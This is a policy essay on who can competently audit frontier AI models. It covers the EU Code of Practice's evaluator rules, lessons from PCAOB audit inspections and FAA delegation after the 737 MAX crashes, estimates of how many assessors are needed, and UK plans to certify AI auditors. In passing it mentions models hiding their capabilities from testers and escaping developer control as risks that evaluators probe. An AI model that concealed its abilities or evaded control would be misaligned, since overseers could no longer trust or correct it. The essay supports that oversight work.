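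The chapter names four risks that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. A company must itself test for the risks it identifies and, with two exceptions, must also have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test the model. Their work includes testing whether safeguards hold up under attack. They do not have to judge whether the company's safety framework as a whole is adequate, so most of that review is left to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these duties.

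An evaluator is adequately qualified if it has significant expertise in the risk, skill and experience in evaluating models, and suitable information security. It must also agree to protect any confidential business information it needs to access. It does not need accreditation, a licence or a minimum number of staff.

The chapter is more specific about the people who do the tests, whether they work for the company or an outside evaluator. The team must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk. Signs of this include a relevant PhD, recognised publications or equivalent experience; having developed a widely used or peer-reviewed evaluation method; and three years' work in a directly relevant field. These are only indications. A virologist with a PhD might never have prompted a model, so the required combination matters more than any one item on the list.

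The chapter's testing rules are stricter than anything in ISO 42006. Testers must use state-of-the-art methods to draw out the model's abilities and reduce the risk that it hides them. They must be at least as skilled as the people who might misuse the model. Evaluators should get enough computing power, engineering help and, where appropriate, a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The chapter suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most tests. The company may not store or analyse the evaluators' test runs without their permission.

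One clause weakens the check on competence. The company must make sure the evaluation team has enough staff, but if it hires an outside evaluator, it may rely on the evaluator's assurance. An evaluator that wanted the contract could promise that two people were enough, and the clause would not require the company to check.

### When a company may go without

The first exception is for a model that is at least as safe as an earlier one. The earlier model must generally have gone through the full risk assessment or have been on the market before the Code appeared. The new model must score at most negligibly higher on quick benchmarks, and the company must know of no other reason to expect more risk.

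The company makes this comparison itself. Suppose the invented company uses its 150 biology questions, which come from a textbook. Both models answer nearly all of them correctly, so their scores match even if the new model is much better at working out why an experiment failed. The chapter requires state-of-the-art benchmarks and a wide safety margin for uncertainty, which ought to rule out this test. But a company with weak testers may not realise that its benchmark is poor, and the exception would then excuse it from hiring outside evaluators who could identify the problem.

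The second exception applies if the company looks for a qualified evaluator and fails to appoint one. The company must start looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notify the evaluators it identifies. If it still can't appoint one, it may go ahead, but it must consider the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

Taking that seriously could change a company's decision. Suppose a company considers a score of 60% on a hacking test too dangerous, and its model scores 55% when its own staff run the test. In the past, outside testers have raised such scores by up to 8 points through better elicitation. A careful company would add those 8 points, get 63%, and hold the model back or strengthen its safeguards. But because the chapter does not fix the size of the adjustment, a less careful company could only describe the uncertainty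 in writing and release the model.

The exception is reasonable in a small field, where a company might otherwise be unable to comply simply because all the good evaluators were busy. But it gives companies little reason to offer evaluators attractive terms. A public call and a 20-day test would together take at least eight weeks, so a company that started three weeks before release could hardly claim to have searched early. It would be harder to prove that a company that searched on time had offered too little money.

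The Code's first draft would have required enough independent testing before release and named the AI Office as one possible tester, according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*. The final chapter leaves out the AI Office's testing role. The office does not seem to have published any further criteria for evaluators since.

### The AI Office's own expertise

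The company first decides whether an evaluator is qualified. In the model report it sends to the AI Office, it must then explain its choice, or explain why it used no outside evaluator. The AI Office can disagree, and has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models since August 2026. Its staff therefore need to know enough about testing to recognise a poor evaluator even when the company describes it favourably.

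The AI Office has hired 38 new employees to monitor AI companies, according to an Associated Press story cited by McConvey (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement reshapes Europe's technology strategy*. That total does not show how many of them can test a model for biological or cyber risks. In 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the chapter praised the AI Office's existing staff but wanted many more: 100 in its AI safety unit, and 200 to implement the whole Act. They also wrote that nobody there had the job of following developments at the frontier, because urgent deadlines took up everyone's time. They recommended a separate unit for this, staffed by people who had done technical work on frontier models.

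That would also help in judging evaluators. In early 2025, a good evaluator of automated AI research might have tested whether a model could complete a set of research tasks. By August 2026, Anthropic's models had saturated the company's best tests of this kind, and an evaluator that still relied on such tests would have been out of date. An official who had not followed the change could easily have accepted that evaluator because of its earlier work.

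The Omnibus requires the Commission to give the AI Office adequate resources, including enough permanent staff with deep technical expertise, but leaves the amount to the EU's budget process. It also lets the AI Office appoint outside experts and auditors when it supervises AI systems that developers have built on their own general-purpose models. If such a system is high-risk and needs an outside assessment before sale, the AI Office is responsible for the assessment, and the Commission must have a notified body carry it out. This arrangement excludes AI in regulated products, so it will mostly cover biometric systems.

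In this small category, the developer pays the notified body, but the Commission assigns the work and can withdraw it at once if the body performs badly. This unusual arrangement is close to the clearinghouse that the Federation of American Scientists proposes. The Commission would also see several assessments by the same body and could learn which bodies do careful work.

### Two ways to handle a shortage

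Once the rules apply, a developer that needs a notified body's certificate cannot lawfully sell its product without it, even if no body is available. This protects the public from unchecked products, but it puts great pressure on governments when bodies are scarce. Legislators responded by postponing the deadline, first for medical devices and then for AI. Under the Code, a shortage of evaluators need not delay a release, because the company can release its model without an outside test. While legislators keep postponing a strict requirement, it may protect people no better than a flexible one with an exception.

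The notified body rules are more detailed than the Code about the organisation doing the checking, since Article 31 covers insurance, legal status, staffing and conflicts of interest, most of which the Code leaves open. But the Code is far more detailed about what makes a test of a frontier model good. An official could use its rules on elicitation, access and time to find specific faults in an evaluator's work, which would be much harder to do with Article 31's requirement of "requisite competence".

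The Code also suits the organisations that already do this work. The twelve-person firm could probably qualify to test for biological risks once it had suitable security, since its engineers have tested models and its two professors know virology. METR and Apollo Research would have little difficulty meeting the skill criteria. To become notified bodies, all of them would need permanent staff for work they may now contract out, and would have to show that they were independent of each developer's competitors. They could still work for competing developers, as notified bodies normally do for competing manufacturers, but the requirement might cause trouble for an evaluator that tests one company's models with free computing credits from another.

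The AI Office could make the Code's test of competence stricter without creating a licence. It receives reports from all the signatories, so it can compare how different evaluators tested for the same risk, and it could publish its reasons whenever it found an evaluator unqualified. Companies would then know which choices it was likely to reject, and evaluators would know what to improve. It could also record each case in which a company looked for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. If three companies could not find anyone to test for harmful manipulation in the same year, the EU would have evidence of a skills shortage. If only one company failed and the others each found an evaluator within a month, the AI Office would have good reason to ask that company what terms it had offered.

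## How financial audit and aircraft certification check the checkers

In the United States, a regulator called the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) judges company auditors by their finished work. Congress created it in 2002, after the Enron scandal, to replace a system in which audit firms reviewed one another. Aviation regulators instead let qualified employees of aircraft manufacturers do much of the checking.

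### Licences and registration

To become a certified public accountant, a candidate must pass an exam and meet education and experience requirements, according to the Cato Institute. States have raised the education requirement to 150 credit hours, which added about a year of study.

States adopted this rule at different times, which allowed *Occupational Licensing and Accountant Quality* (Barrios, 2021) to compare accountants who qualified under it with those who did not. The rule reduced the number of entrants, keeping out strong candidates as well as weak ones. Those who qualified under it did no better on labour-market measures of quality. Other researchers, in work described by MIT Sloan, examined 30 years of misconduct and found no sign that the extra year had reduced it. One likely reason is that most states let candidates fill the additional hours with any courses they liked, according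 to the Cato Institute.

This is good evidence against a badly aimed requirement, but it doesn't show that the exam is useless. A rule that every AI auditor must have a doctorate could fail in the same way.

Audit firms must also register with the PCAOB before auditing companies listed in the United States. An applicant describes its clients, its quality controls and any legal trouble, but doesn't perform a trial audit. Firms can lose their registration for reasons other than poor work. In November 2026 the board sent 97 firms a notice of "delinquency and impending withdrawal", according to PCAOB's *All Auditor Updates* (2026), probably because they had missed filings or fees.

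### Re-examining finished audits

The PCAOB tests audit firms mainly by inspecting their finished audits. Every year it inspects the firms that audit more than 100 listed companies, and it inspects smaller American firms at least once every three years. Its inspectors choose some of a firm's audits and examine parts of the files. The most serious common finding, a "Part I.A deficiency", means that the auditor signed an opinion without enough evidence to support it.

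PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026), for example, describes Deloitte's audit of a company that sells consumer staples. For some business units, Deloitte had not identified and tested any controls over the accuracy of the prices the company used to record revenue. One of its samples was also too small.

In 2025, inspectors examined parts of 780 audits by 143 firms. *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (Jha, 2026) gives the share of those audits with a Part I.A deficiency.

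| Audit firms | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) | 20% | 8% |
| Six US firms in global networks, including the Big Four | 26% | 13% |
| Other US firms with more than 100 listed clients | 52% | 18% |
| Other US firms with 100 or fewer listed clients | 53% | 32% |
| Foreign firms in global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Other foreign firms | 76% | 58% |
| All inspected firms | 38% | 23% |

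All these firms had registered, and licensed accountants led their audits. Yet even among the six largest American firms, the 2025 rates ranged from 5% at Deloitte and EY to 34% at BDO (Flook, 2026, *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*). Inspections therefore reveal differences between firms that a list of credentials would not.

### Why these are not failure rates

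Inspectors seek out audits that are likely to have problems, so the 23% doesn't measure the share of all audits that were deficient. Of the 64 Deloitte audits inspected in 2025, inspectors picked 48 for their risk and 12 at random, and a special team chose the other four to study particular topics.

Suppose a firm does 1,000 audits a year, 200 of them risky. If 20% of the risky audits and 2% of the others are deficient, the firm's true deficiency rate is 5.6%. If inspectors choose 48 of the risky audits and another 12 at random from all 1,000, they will find about ten deficient audits out of 60, or 17%. That is about three times the true rate, even if the inspectors judge every audit correctly.

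The random selections would give a fairer estimate if there were more of them. All three deficient Deloitte audits in 2025 came from the 48 risky ones. None of the 12 random ones was deficient, but by the formula used earlier for failed attacks, that result is consistent with a true deficiency rate as high as 22%.

The rates are also hard to interpret for other reasons. Inspectors read only part of each file, so they may miss deficiencies in the rest. And a deficient audit doesn't mean that the company's accounts were wrong. Inspectors usually can't tell, because they see the auditor's records and the company's public statements but not the company's own books. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) points out that 312 audits reviewed in 2025 led to only one restatement, or correction of a company's published accounts. The Center represents audit firms, but its point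 is sound. An inspection mostly tests whether the auditor had good grounds for an opinion, which is also the most that anyone could usually establish about a reviewer of AI safety plans.

### A suspicious improvement

The Big Four's deficiency rate in PCAOB inspections fell from 26% in 2023 to 8% in 2025. George Kramer, who was a PCAOB lawyer for 12 years, doubts that the firms improved so quickly. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), he calculates that the earlier trend would have led to a rate of 14% to 17%. EY's rate fell from 28% to 5% in one year, and Kramer puts the odds of that happening by chance at 1 in 6,000.

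Kramer suspects that the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) became more lenient, but admits that this theory is speculative. Firms see a draft of their inspection report and have 30 days to challenge it with the PCAOB. They can then ask the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, to review the final findings. All of this happens in private.

Some evidence points the other way. In September 2025, months before the current chair took office, the acting chair said that early results for the largest firms already showed fewer flaws, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Major Audit Flaws Drop in Early Inspections From US Regulator* (2025). But Canada's regulator found significant problems in 23% of the files it inspected in 2025, barely down from 24% in 2024 (CPAB, 2026). Canada's rate had fallen by ten percentage points the year before, though, and the two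 countries inspect different firms and clients. The public evidence isn't enough to tell whether auditors improved or inspectors became more lenient.

A regulator could make it easier to tell whether its inspection standard has changed by including a few old files in each year's inspections, without telling the inspectors which ones. If inspectors in 2025 passed files that their predecessors had found deficient, that would show that the standard had changed. An AI regulator could do this from its first year.

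### Whether inspection improves audits

The best evidence that audit oversight matters comes from what happened when it was introduced. *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2015) measured how strongly share prices moved when companies announced unexpected profits or losses. If investors trust the accounts more, the same surprise should move the price further. After the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, began inspecting large American auditors, the response rose by almost 20% compared with companies whose foreign auditors it was not yet inspecting. A surprise that had moved a share price by 1% would now move it by nearly 1.2%.

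The study measures investors' trust, which could rise even if audits didn't improve, and it can't separate the effect of inspections from that of new standards and penalties. Gipper and Leuz had held research or advisory roles at the PCAOB, although the board didn't fund the study.

*Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* comes closer to measuring the audits themselves. Some governments barred the PCAOB from inspecting auditors in their countries, which created a comparison group. Auditors that the board could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might not survive and to report serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. The two groups had looked alike before inspections began, so better auditors in the countries that allowed inspections are less likely to explain the difference.

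These studies and the research on the 150-hour rule suggest that re-examining finished work does more good than adding entry requirements, but the comparison is unfair. The licensing research measured the effect of one more year of education on people who already had to pass an exam, while the inspection studies compared a new system of oversight with much weaker oversight or none. AI auditors have no compulsory exam now, so introducing one might help more than the accountants' extra year did.

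### The PCAOB today

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a proposal to abolish the PCAOB, but the Senate removed the proposal. The SEC then dismissed four of the board's five members, according to Parker Poe's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*. It also cut the board's 2026 budget by 9.4% to $362.1 million (SEC, 2026). The board has approved a $350 million budget for 2027, which the SEC must still approve (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*).

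PCAOB's *Draft 2026-2030 Strategic Plan Goals and Objectives* (2026) also proposed focusing inspections on each firm's system of quality control, with reviews of individual audits as a supplement. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026) reports that the chair, Demetrios Logothetis, said relying more on firms' own assessments of risky clients could let the board inspect more audits.

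Good quality control could prevent mistakes in thousands of audits that no inspector will open. But if inspectors spend less time on individual files, their work will become more like an ISO 42001 audit. They might confirm that a senior partner approved every sample size but not notice that one sample was too small.

### How much of this would work for AI

An AI regulator would have far fewer audits to inspect than the PCAOB. Under the June draft of the federal licensing bill, six developers would need about 30 audits in total over three years. The regulator could re-examine every audit, which would avoid biased selection.

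The regulator would still have trouble ranking the auditors, because each would have completed so few audits. Suppose one auditor does deficient work 10% of the time and another 30% of the time, and each completes six audits. The better auditor has a 53% chance of a clean record and the worse one a 12% chance. The regulator therefore couldn't tell much from one deficient audit about which kind of auditor it was dealing with. Its inspectors would learn more from the reasons for a mistake than from a deficiency rate.

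The bigger difference is that financial auditors have settled standards. When PCAOB inspectors criticised Deloitte for not testing the controls over prices, they cited a numbered paragraph in the standards that required the test. Even without such a paragraph, inspectors of AI audits could object to bad arithmetic or missing records, but they would have much less to cite against an auditor who accepted a threat model that left out a gradual speed-up of AI research. Two good inspectors might disagree about whether the omission was a mistake.

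Confidentiality would also be harder to protect. The PCAOB publishes its findings about individual audits but replaces clients' names with labels such as "Issuer A". There are only about half a dozen frontier developers, so readers could easily guess which one a label referred to. Inspections also depend on auditors keeping good files, but Illinois will let developers restrict auditors' note-taking, so an inspector there might have almost nothing to re-examine.

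### How the FAA delegates its checks

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design of a new airliner before airlines can fly it. The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part itself, and many of the people who best understand a new flight-control system work for the company that designed it. Congress therefore allows the FAA to delegate certification work. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office reported that delegates, some of whom did not work for manufacturers, performed more than 90% of the FAA's certification activities.

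A manufacturer submits certification plans, each explaining how the company will show that one part of the aircraft meets the rules. The FAA decides which plans to review itself and which to leave to delegates, who are engineers employed by the manufacturer. They examine and approve the evidence on the FAA's behalf. The FAA used to appoint these engineers individually, and they reported directly to it. Under rules it adopted in 2005, it can instead authorise a unit inside the company, and the company chooses the unit's members.

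By the time of the 737 MAX, Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people, and the FAA office that oversaw it had about 45. The FAA at first delegated 28 of the aircraft's 87 certification plans. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, according to the Transportation Department's Inspector General.

### What investigators found about the 737 MAX

Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a faulty reading from a single sensor triggered MCAS, software that automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down.

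Boeing originally designed MCAS to move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. It later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees so that the software would also work at low speeds. The Inspector General found that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change but that key certification engineers did not. The FAA did not do its own detailed analysis of MCAS until January 2019, after the first crash.

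The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, reported in October 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's proposed checks were adequate. It urged the FAA to review whether the office overseeing Boeing had enough experienced specialists. The panel thus identified a lack of technical capacity as well as a failure to pass on information. Experienced engineers are more likely to ask whether anything has changed when nobody has told them about a change.

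Most of the delegates were well qualified, but Boeing paid them and managed their careers, and the panel found signs of undue pressure on them. In a 2016 Boeing survey obtained by the House Transportation Committee, 39% of the delegates who responded said they had perceived such pressure. The committee's Democratic majority also reported that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation in a simulator, and had considered the result catastrophic. Boeing had assumed in its safety case that pilots would respond within about four seconds. The committee found that some delegates knew of the test but did not tell the FAA.

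The delegates could understand the simulator result, but their position discouraged them from acting on it, so a harder exam would not have fixed the problem. Another official committee, appointed by the Transportation Secretary, was less critical in January 2020. It considered the certification system effective and wanted to keep delegation. That view is defensible as a judgement on the whole system, since airline travel was very safe by then, but it doesn't address the specific findings about MCAS.

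### The reforms

Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Since 2022 the FAA has had to approve each new member of a manufacturer's unit. The law forbids managers from interfering with the delegates and protects the delegates' right to speak directly to the FAA. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about their systems, including later changes. Before the FAA delegates certain decisions about critical features, it must also check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave.

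An expert panel required by the law examined the results at Boeing and reported in February 2024. Boeing had reorganised its unit in a way that left fewer opportunities for retaliation, but the panel thought managers could still punish delegates through their pay or their ranking for layoffs. The FAA has also used its power to withdraw or shorten permission. In 2019 it took back the final safety check of each new 737 MAX, and it returned part of that work to Boeing only in September 2025. In 2022 it renewed Boeing's authority for three years instead of the five Boeing wanted.

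### Delegation and AI

AI regulators face the same shortage that led the FAA to delegate, and might be tempted to delegate too. A government could, for example, authorise some of OpenAI's own engineers to approve the company's tests, since they would know the systems better than almost any outsider. The 737 MAX suggests that the government would also need its own engineers, with enough knowledge to question an approval and enough time to follow later changes to a model. The assessors now working inside OpenAI are more independent than Boeing's delegates in that their own organisations employ them and set their pay, but OpenAI controls much of what they see.

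The comparison is weakest when it comes to failure data. Aviation engineers have decades of records on how often parts break and how crews respond. They aim to keep a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system to about one in a billion flight hours, and they can estimate many of the numbers that go into that calculation. After the first MAX crash, FAA analysts estimated that the aircraft could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed MCAS. (The FAA warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying.)

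An AI evaluator has no comparable record of how often a model helps someone make a virus or escapes its developer's control. Even in aviation, the data didn't help much with a new system that depended on an untested assumption about pilots. Most of the important questions about a frontier model also involve new systems and untested assumptions, so a regulator that delegated them would be unlikely to catch a delegate's mistake from statistics.

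## Where the qualified people work and how to find more

A regulator that wants to question an AI developer's engineers, as the FAA should have questioned Boeing's about MCAS, needs engineers of its own. It must hire them from the same small field that verification bodies and developers hire from. There seems to be no public count of the people in this field, so anyone measuring the shortage has to estimate it from budgets, job advertisements and staff lists.

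### Who employs them now

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, probably has the largest team outside the AI companies. Its parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), says the institute has more than 100 technical staff, has tested over 30 models and has access agreements with the major frontier developers. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

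CAISI, its American counterpart, is much smaller. The British institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, but Representative Trahan's office gave its budget as $15 million. CAISI, now called CAISSI, has lost staff and has no permanent head, according to an Associated Press story in El Comercio, *Crece la preocupación por la seguridad de la IA en EE. UU*.

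The best guide to the capacity of METR and Apollo Research is how many people they have sent to a single job. Apollo committed six people to OpenAI for four months, and METR sent two to investigate the Hugging Face incident. The frontier companies surely employ more people who could do this work, but there seems to be no reliable public figure for how many.

There are also few public figures on pay. One job advertisement, the AI Security Institute's *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* (2026), gives a scale from £65,000 to £145,000. Nearly half of the top figure is a "technical allowance" added to an ordinary civil service salary. The institute also pays 28.97% of the basic salary into a pension, or about £21,600 a year at the top of the scale. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, told a US House hearing that people who can test models could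 easily earn more in the private sector.

Some people move from the companies into government. The AI Security Institute says its chief technology officer led OpenAI's governance team, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, also came from OpenAI. In April 2026 CAISI recruited Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as its director, and the White House removed him four days into the job. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. The government had found an expert willing to do the job, so it did not lose him because of a shortage of qualified people.

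*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on California's AI law, names 18 writers and advisers, and its notes show that six have since changed jobs. Two went to frontier companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, and two to Coefficient Giving, which makes grants. One joined California's emergency services office and one joined the Ada Lovelace Institute, but none went to a verification body. Most of the 18 are policy specialists rather than testers, and the group is far too small to show how common such moves are.

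### How many assessors the work needs

A rough calculation shows how many assessors an audit regime might need. The inputs below are assumptions, though several are based on real cases. Six companies signed the White House accord, and the EU Code of Practice's drafters expected 5 to 15 signatories. The Code names four risks and suggests allowing 20 business days for most tests. The federal licensing bill would require adequacy reviews twice a year, and Illinois will require a compliance review every year. The longest adequacy review assumed, 17 weeks, matches the four months Apollo spent at OpenAI.

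| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 5 | 6 | 15 |
| Compliance reviews per developer each year | 1, by 3 people for 4 weeks | 1, by 5 people for 8 weeks | 1, by 8 people for 10 weeks |
| Adequacy reviews per developer each year | 1, by 5 people for 6 weeks | 2, each by 8 people for 10 weeks | 2, each by 12 people for 17 weeks |
| New models tested per developer each year | 2 | 3 | 4 |
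| Effort to test one model for one of four risks | 2 people for 4 weeks | 4 people for 4 weeks | 6 people for 6 weeks |
| Person-weeks per developer each year | 106 | 392 | 1,064 |
| Full-time assessors needed | 15 | 67 | 456 |

In the middle case, each developer needs 40 person-weeks of compliance review, 160 of adequacy review and 192 of testing, or 392 in total. Six developers need 2,352. If each assessor spends 35 weeks a year on reviews and the rest on leave, training and building new tests, the work requires 67 assessors.

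The high estimate is 30 times the low one, mostly because the number depends on which developers legislators would choose to cover and how thorough they would require a review to be. If each developer released six models a year instead of three, the middle estimate would rise from 67 to 100. California's November recommendations would require verification throughout training, so assessors might have to stay permanently. If each of six developers had a standing team of six, the size of Apollo's, for each of the four risks, that would take 144 people.

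None of these numbers is large. The middle estimate is smaller than the technical staff of the British institute, which is already busy with its own research and testing. But some specialists are scarcer than the total suggests. Testing for one risk, such as biological weapons, takes about eight of the 67. If four developers released models in the same month, they would need 16 biology testers at once, eight more than the total includes. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host, says there are not yet enough qualified evaluators to audit every frontier company in depth. He may be biased because he urges people to take jobs in AI safety, but he is probably right on any of the more demanding assumptions.

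### Shortages that more people would not fix

A verification body can fail to do a review for reasons that look like a lack of staff but aren't.

Money is one constraint. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute warned that low-budget tests could understate how well a model can carry out cyberattacks, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). A model that fails a simulated break-in after an hour might succeed if the tester could afford to run it for a week. CAISI's whole budget would cover the computing for 25 investigations like METR's of the Hugging Face incident, at about $400,000 each.

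Without access, even a well-funded, expert body can do little. Transformer notes that recent OpenAI and Anthropic documents list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI, although people in the field think CAISI has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. CAISI's smaller budget and lack of influence may each explain part of the difference, and in June the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how skilled CAISI's staff are.

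Security clearance excludes some qualified people. The AI Security Institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts and sponsor their visas, but its August advertisement specified a clearance that normally requires candidates to have lived in the UK for the past five years. The institute's careers page gives two or more years for the same clearance. Under either requirement, an experienced evaluator who had just moved from San Francisco could not normally start a job that needed the clearance.

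An employer can often tell these problems apart by looking at where recruitment or the work stops. If good candidates turn down offers, the pay is probably too low. If they accept and then wait months for vetting, the problem is clearance. If assessors sit idle because a developer hasn't sent the logs, the employer needs better access. An employer can be sure that the country needs to train more people only if a well-paid post attracts nobody who can do the work.

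### Britain's plan for a profession

The UK government has tried to address several of these shortages together. DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) covers the whole assurance market, including firms that check hiring software or medical AI. DSIT counts over 524 companies in that market, with about 12,500 employees, but *Going pro?*, by Groves and colleagues, cites a figure of only around 80 companies that specialise in assurance. The 12,500 employees are almost 190 times the middle estimate of 67, yet firms told DSIT that they struggled to find people with the full range of skills, and presumably few of those employees have tested a frontier model.

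DSIT considered three ways to raise quality: certifying or registering individual professionals, certifying particular methods such as a bias audit, and accrediting whole firms. It chose to start with individuals.

It rejected certifying methods for now because best practice is still changing, and a certificate might imply agreement among experts where there is none. Certification also takes time and money. DSIT cites a survey of a scheme for certifying the security of computer products, in which approval took six months to a year on average and the cost drove many firms away. A small firm with a certified biology test might have to keep using it after it had become too easy, because a better test would need a new certificate. Accreditation of firms had a different problem, which was that the services varied too much and too few standards existed to assess them against. (UKAS was already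 running its pilot for certifiers of AI management, but that covers only one kind of service.)

Professional certification also differs from registration. According to DSIT, certification lets people develop expertise in a subject, and the government can require accredited trainers to deliver it, while a registration authority assesses the skills and experience people already have. Registration might suit an engineer who has spent ten years training models and doesn't need a course, but it requires an authority with agreed professional standards, and DSIT thought it was too early to set one up. It preferred to write a code of ethics and a skills framework first, and then perhaps create a certificate for AI auditors, whose work it considered relatively mature.

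This order is sensible because nobody can examine candidates before deciding what they should know. Following it will not be enough to produce qualified verification bodies, because a certificate shows only what one member of a team can do.

DSIT also worked with the Alan Turing Institute, a research centre, to study what skills AI auditors need. Auditors who examine a company's governance need more leadership and strategy skills, while those who assess systems need deeper technical knowledge. Firms mostly train auditors themselves, because outside courses are expensive and teach little of practical use. One practitioner says "There's no university course for this" in *Where will AI assurance skills come from*, an article from ICAEW, the chartered accountants' institute for England and Wales.

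Progress since the roadmap has been slow. In June 2026 the government launched a consortium, led by BCS, the professional body for computing, to write the code and the skills framework and to list the information that assurance firms need from their clients. Its initial term is one year, according to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*. The other founding members include UKAS, BSI, the National Physical Laboratory and the Ada Lovelace Institute. None of the founding organisations specialises in testing frontier models, so the framework may describe the skills of governance auditors better than those of people who could find a flaw in a biology test.

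The consortium was still working on all three documents in September 2026, according to *One year on* (2026) by techUK, a trade association. DSIT had also promised £11 million for new assurance methods, with applications to open in spring 2026. OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026) listed the fund as active in July, but techUK still planned to discuss at its September event what the fund should pay for "as it opens for applications". The National Physical Laboratory has opened a Centre for AI Measurement, which techUK's *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* lists among the achievements so far. Better measurement could help every assessor, but it doesn't increase the number of assessors.

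### What the practitioners wanted

The most detailed evidence on whether certificates would help comes from *Going pro?*, by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group. Groves and colleagues interviewed 15 people who worked in outside auditing, model evaluation, technical standards or the training of assessors. They asked what AI assurance was for, what a profession of outside assessors could contribute, and what assurance would need to work well.

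Nearly all the interviewees thought accreditation or certification would be useful, but they disagreed about who should run it. Many suggested their own organisation, which is a good reason to discount some of their enthusiasm, though they also acknowledged drawbacks. One said that some certificates "just look nice" while others imply real ability, and that it is hard to tell which are which. Another said that many experienced people don't need one. If the best evaluators don't get certified, employers may come to see a certificate as a sign of inexperience.

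Certificates could also go out of date. One interviewee estimated that methods for evaluating AI agents were "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models. If that is right, someone who qualified in testing chatbots would have learned about a fifth of what the newer work requires. A general certificate could do harm in specialised fields too, if its holder approved a medical system without knowing enough medicine to see the danger.

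Groves and colleagues also concluded from their interviews that a profession needs an agreed scope and set of skills, that standards can narrow the work as well as guide it, and that regulation and customers' demands will do the most to create one. Regulation looks like the stronger driver for frontier AI. A hospital might pay more for software that a respected auditor has checked, but a frontier developer with very few competitors has less to gain from an auditor's approval.

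The study makes seven recommendations, three of which concern skills directly. The first is that assurance organisations should separate the skills every assessor needs from those for particular fields. The second is that certificates should come in modules. A virologist could then take modules on prompting and statistics without studying employment law. The third is that policymakers should promote the relevant skills, for instance through national education programmes. The study also recommends both general and specialised standards, and a strong ethical culture among assessors. The other two recommendations are to encourage the companies that buy AI to rely on assurance, and to show clients how assurance serves their business as well as the public.

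These proposals are reasonable, but 15 interviews can't show that certified assessors do better work. To find out, somebody would have to give certified and uncertified assessors the same flawed safety plan and count the faults each group found. Research on accountants' extra year of study suggests that certified assessors could do little or no better if the certificate taught the wrong things.

### Experience against independence

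AI companies are the obvious place to find people who already have the skills, but recruits from these companies have loyalties, shares and friends there. An independence rule will reduce the supply of reviewers by an amount that depends mainly on whether it bars these recruits from reviewing only the company they have ties to or all AI companies.

Suppose a verification body has 30 assessors, 12 of whom left frontier companies in the past year, two from each of six companies. A rule like AB 1405's, which bars people for 12 months from auditing work they were recently responsible for, would exclude at most two of them from any one audit, leaving at least 28. A rule against anyone who had recently worked for any frontier developer would exclude all 12 from every audit, leaving 18. Those 12 probably know the most about how companies now train their models, so the stricter rule would exclude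 a larger share of the body's expertise than of its assessors.

Conflicts of interest from shares are harder to deal with than those from recent jobs. A former employee may hold stock in a private company that she cannot easily sell, and the conflict lasts until she does. Brundage and colleagues would bar shareholders only from leading an audit. Shareholders could still work on it as specialists, but a specialist who writes the section on biological safeguards may influence the result as much as the leader does.

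People can also be biased without being dishonest. An engineer who spent three years building classifiers at one company may accept the usual assumptions about them without noticing. A team could include her for her knowledge and have someone who hasn't worked there write the conclusions. This costs one extra salary, and it only works if the second person knows enough to disagree with her.

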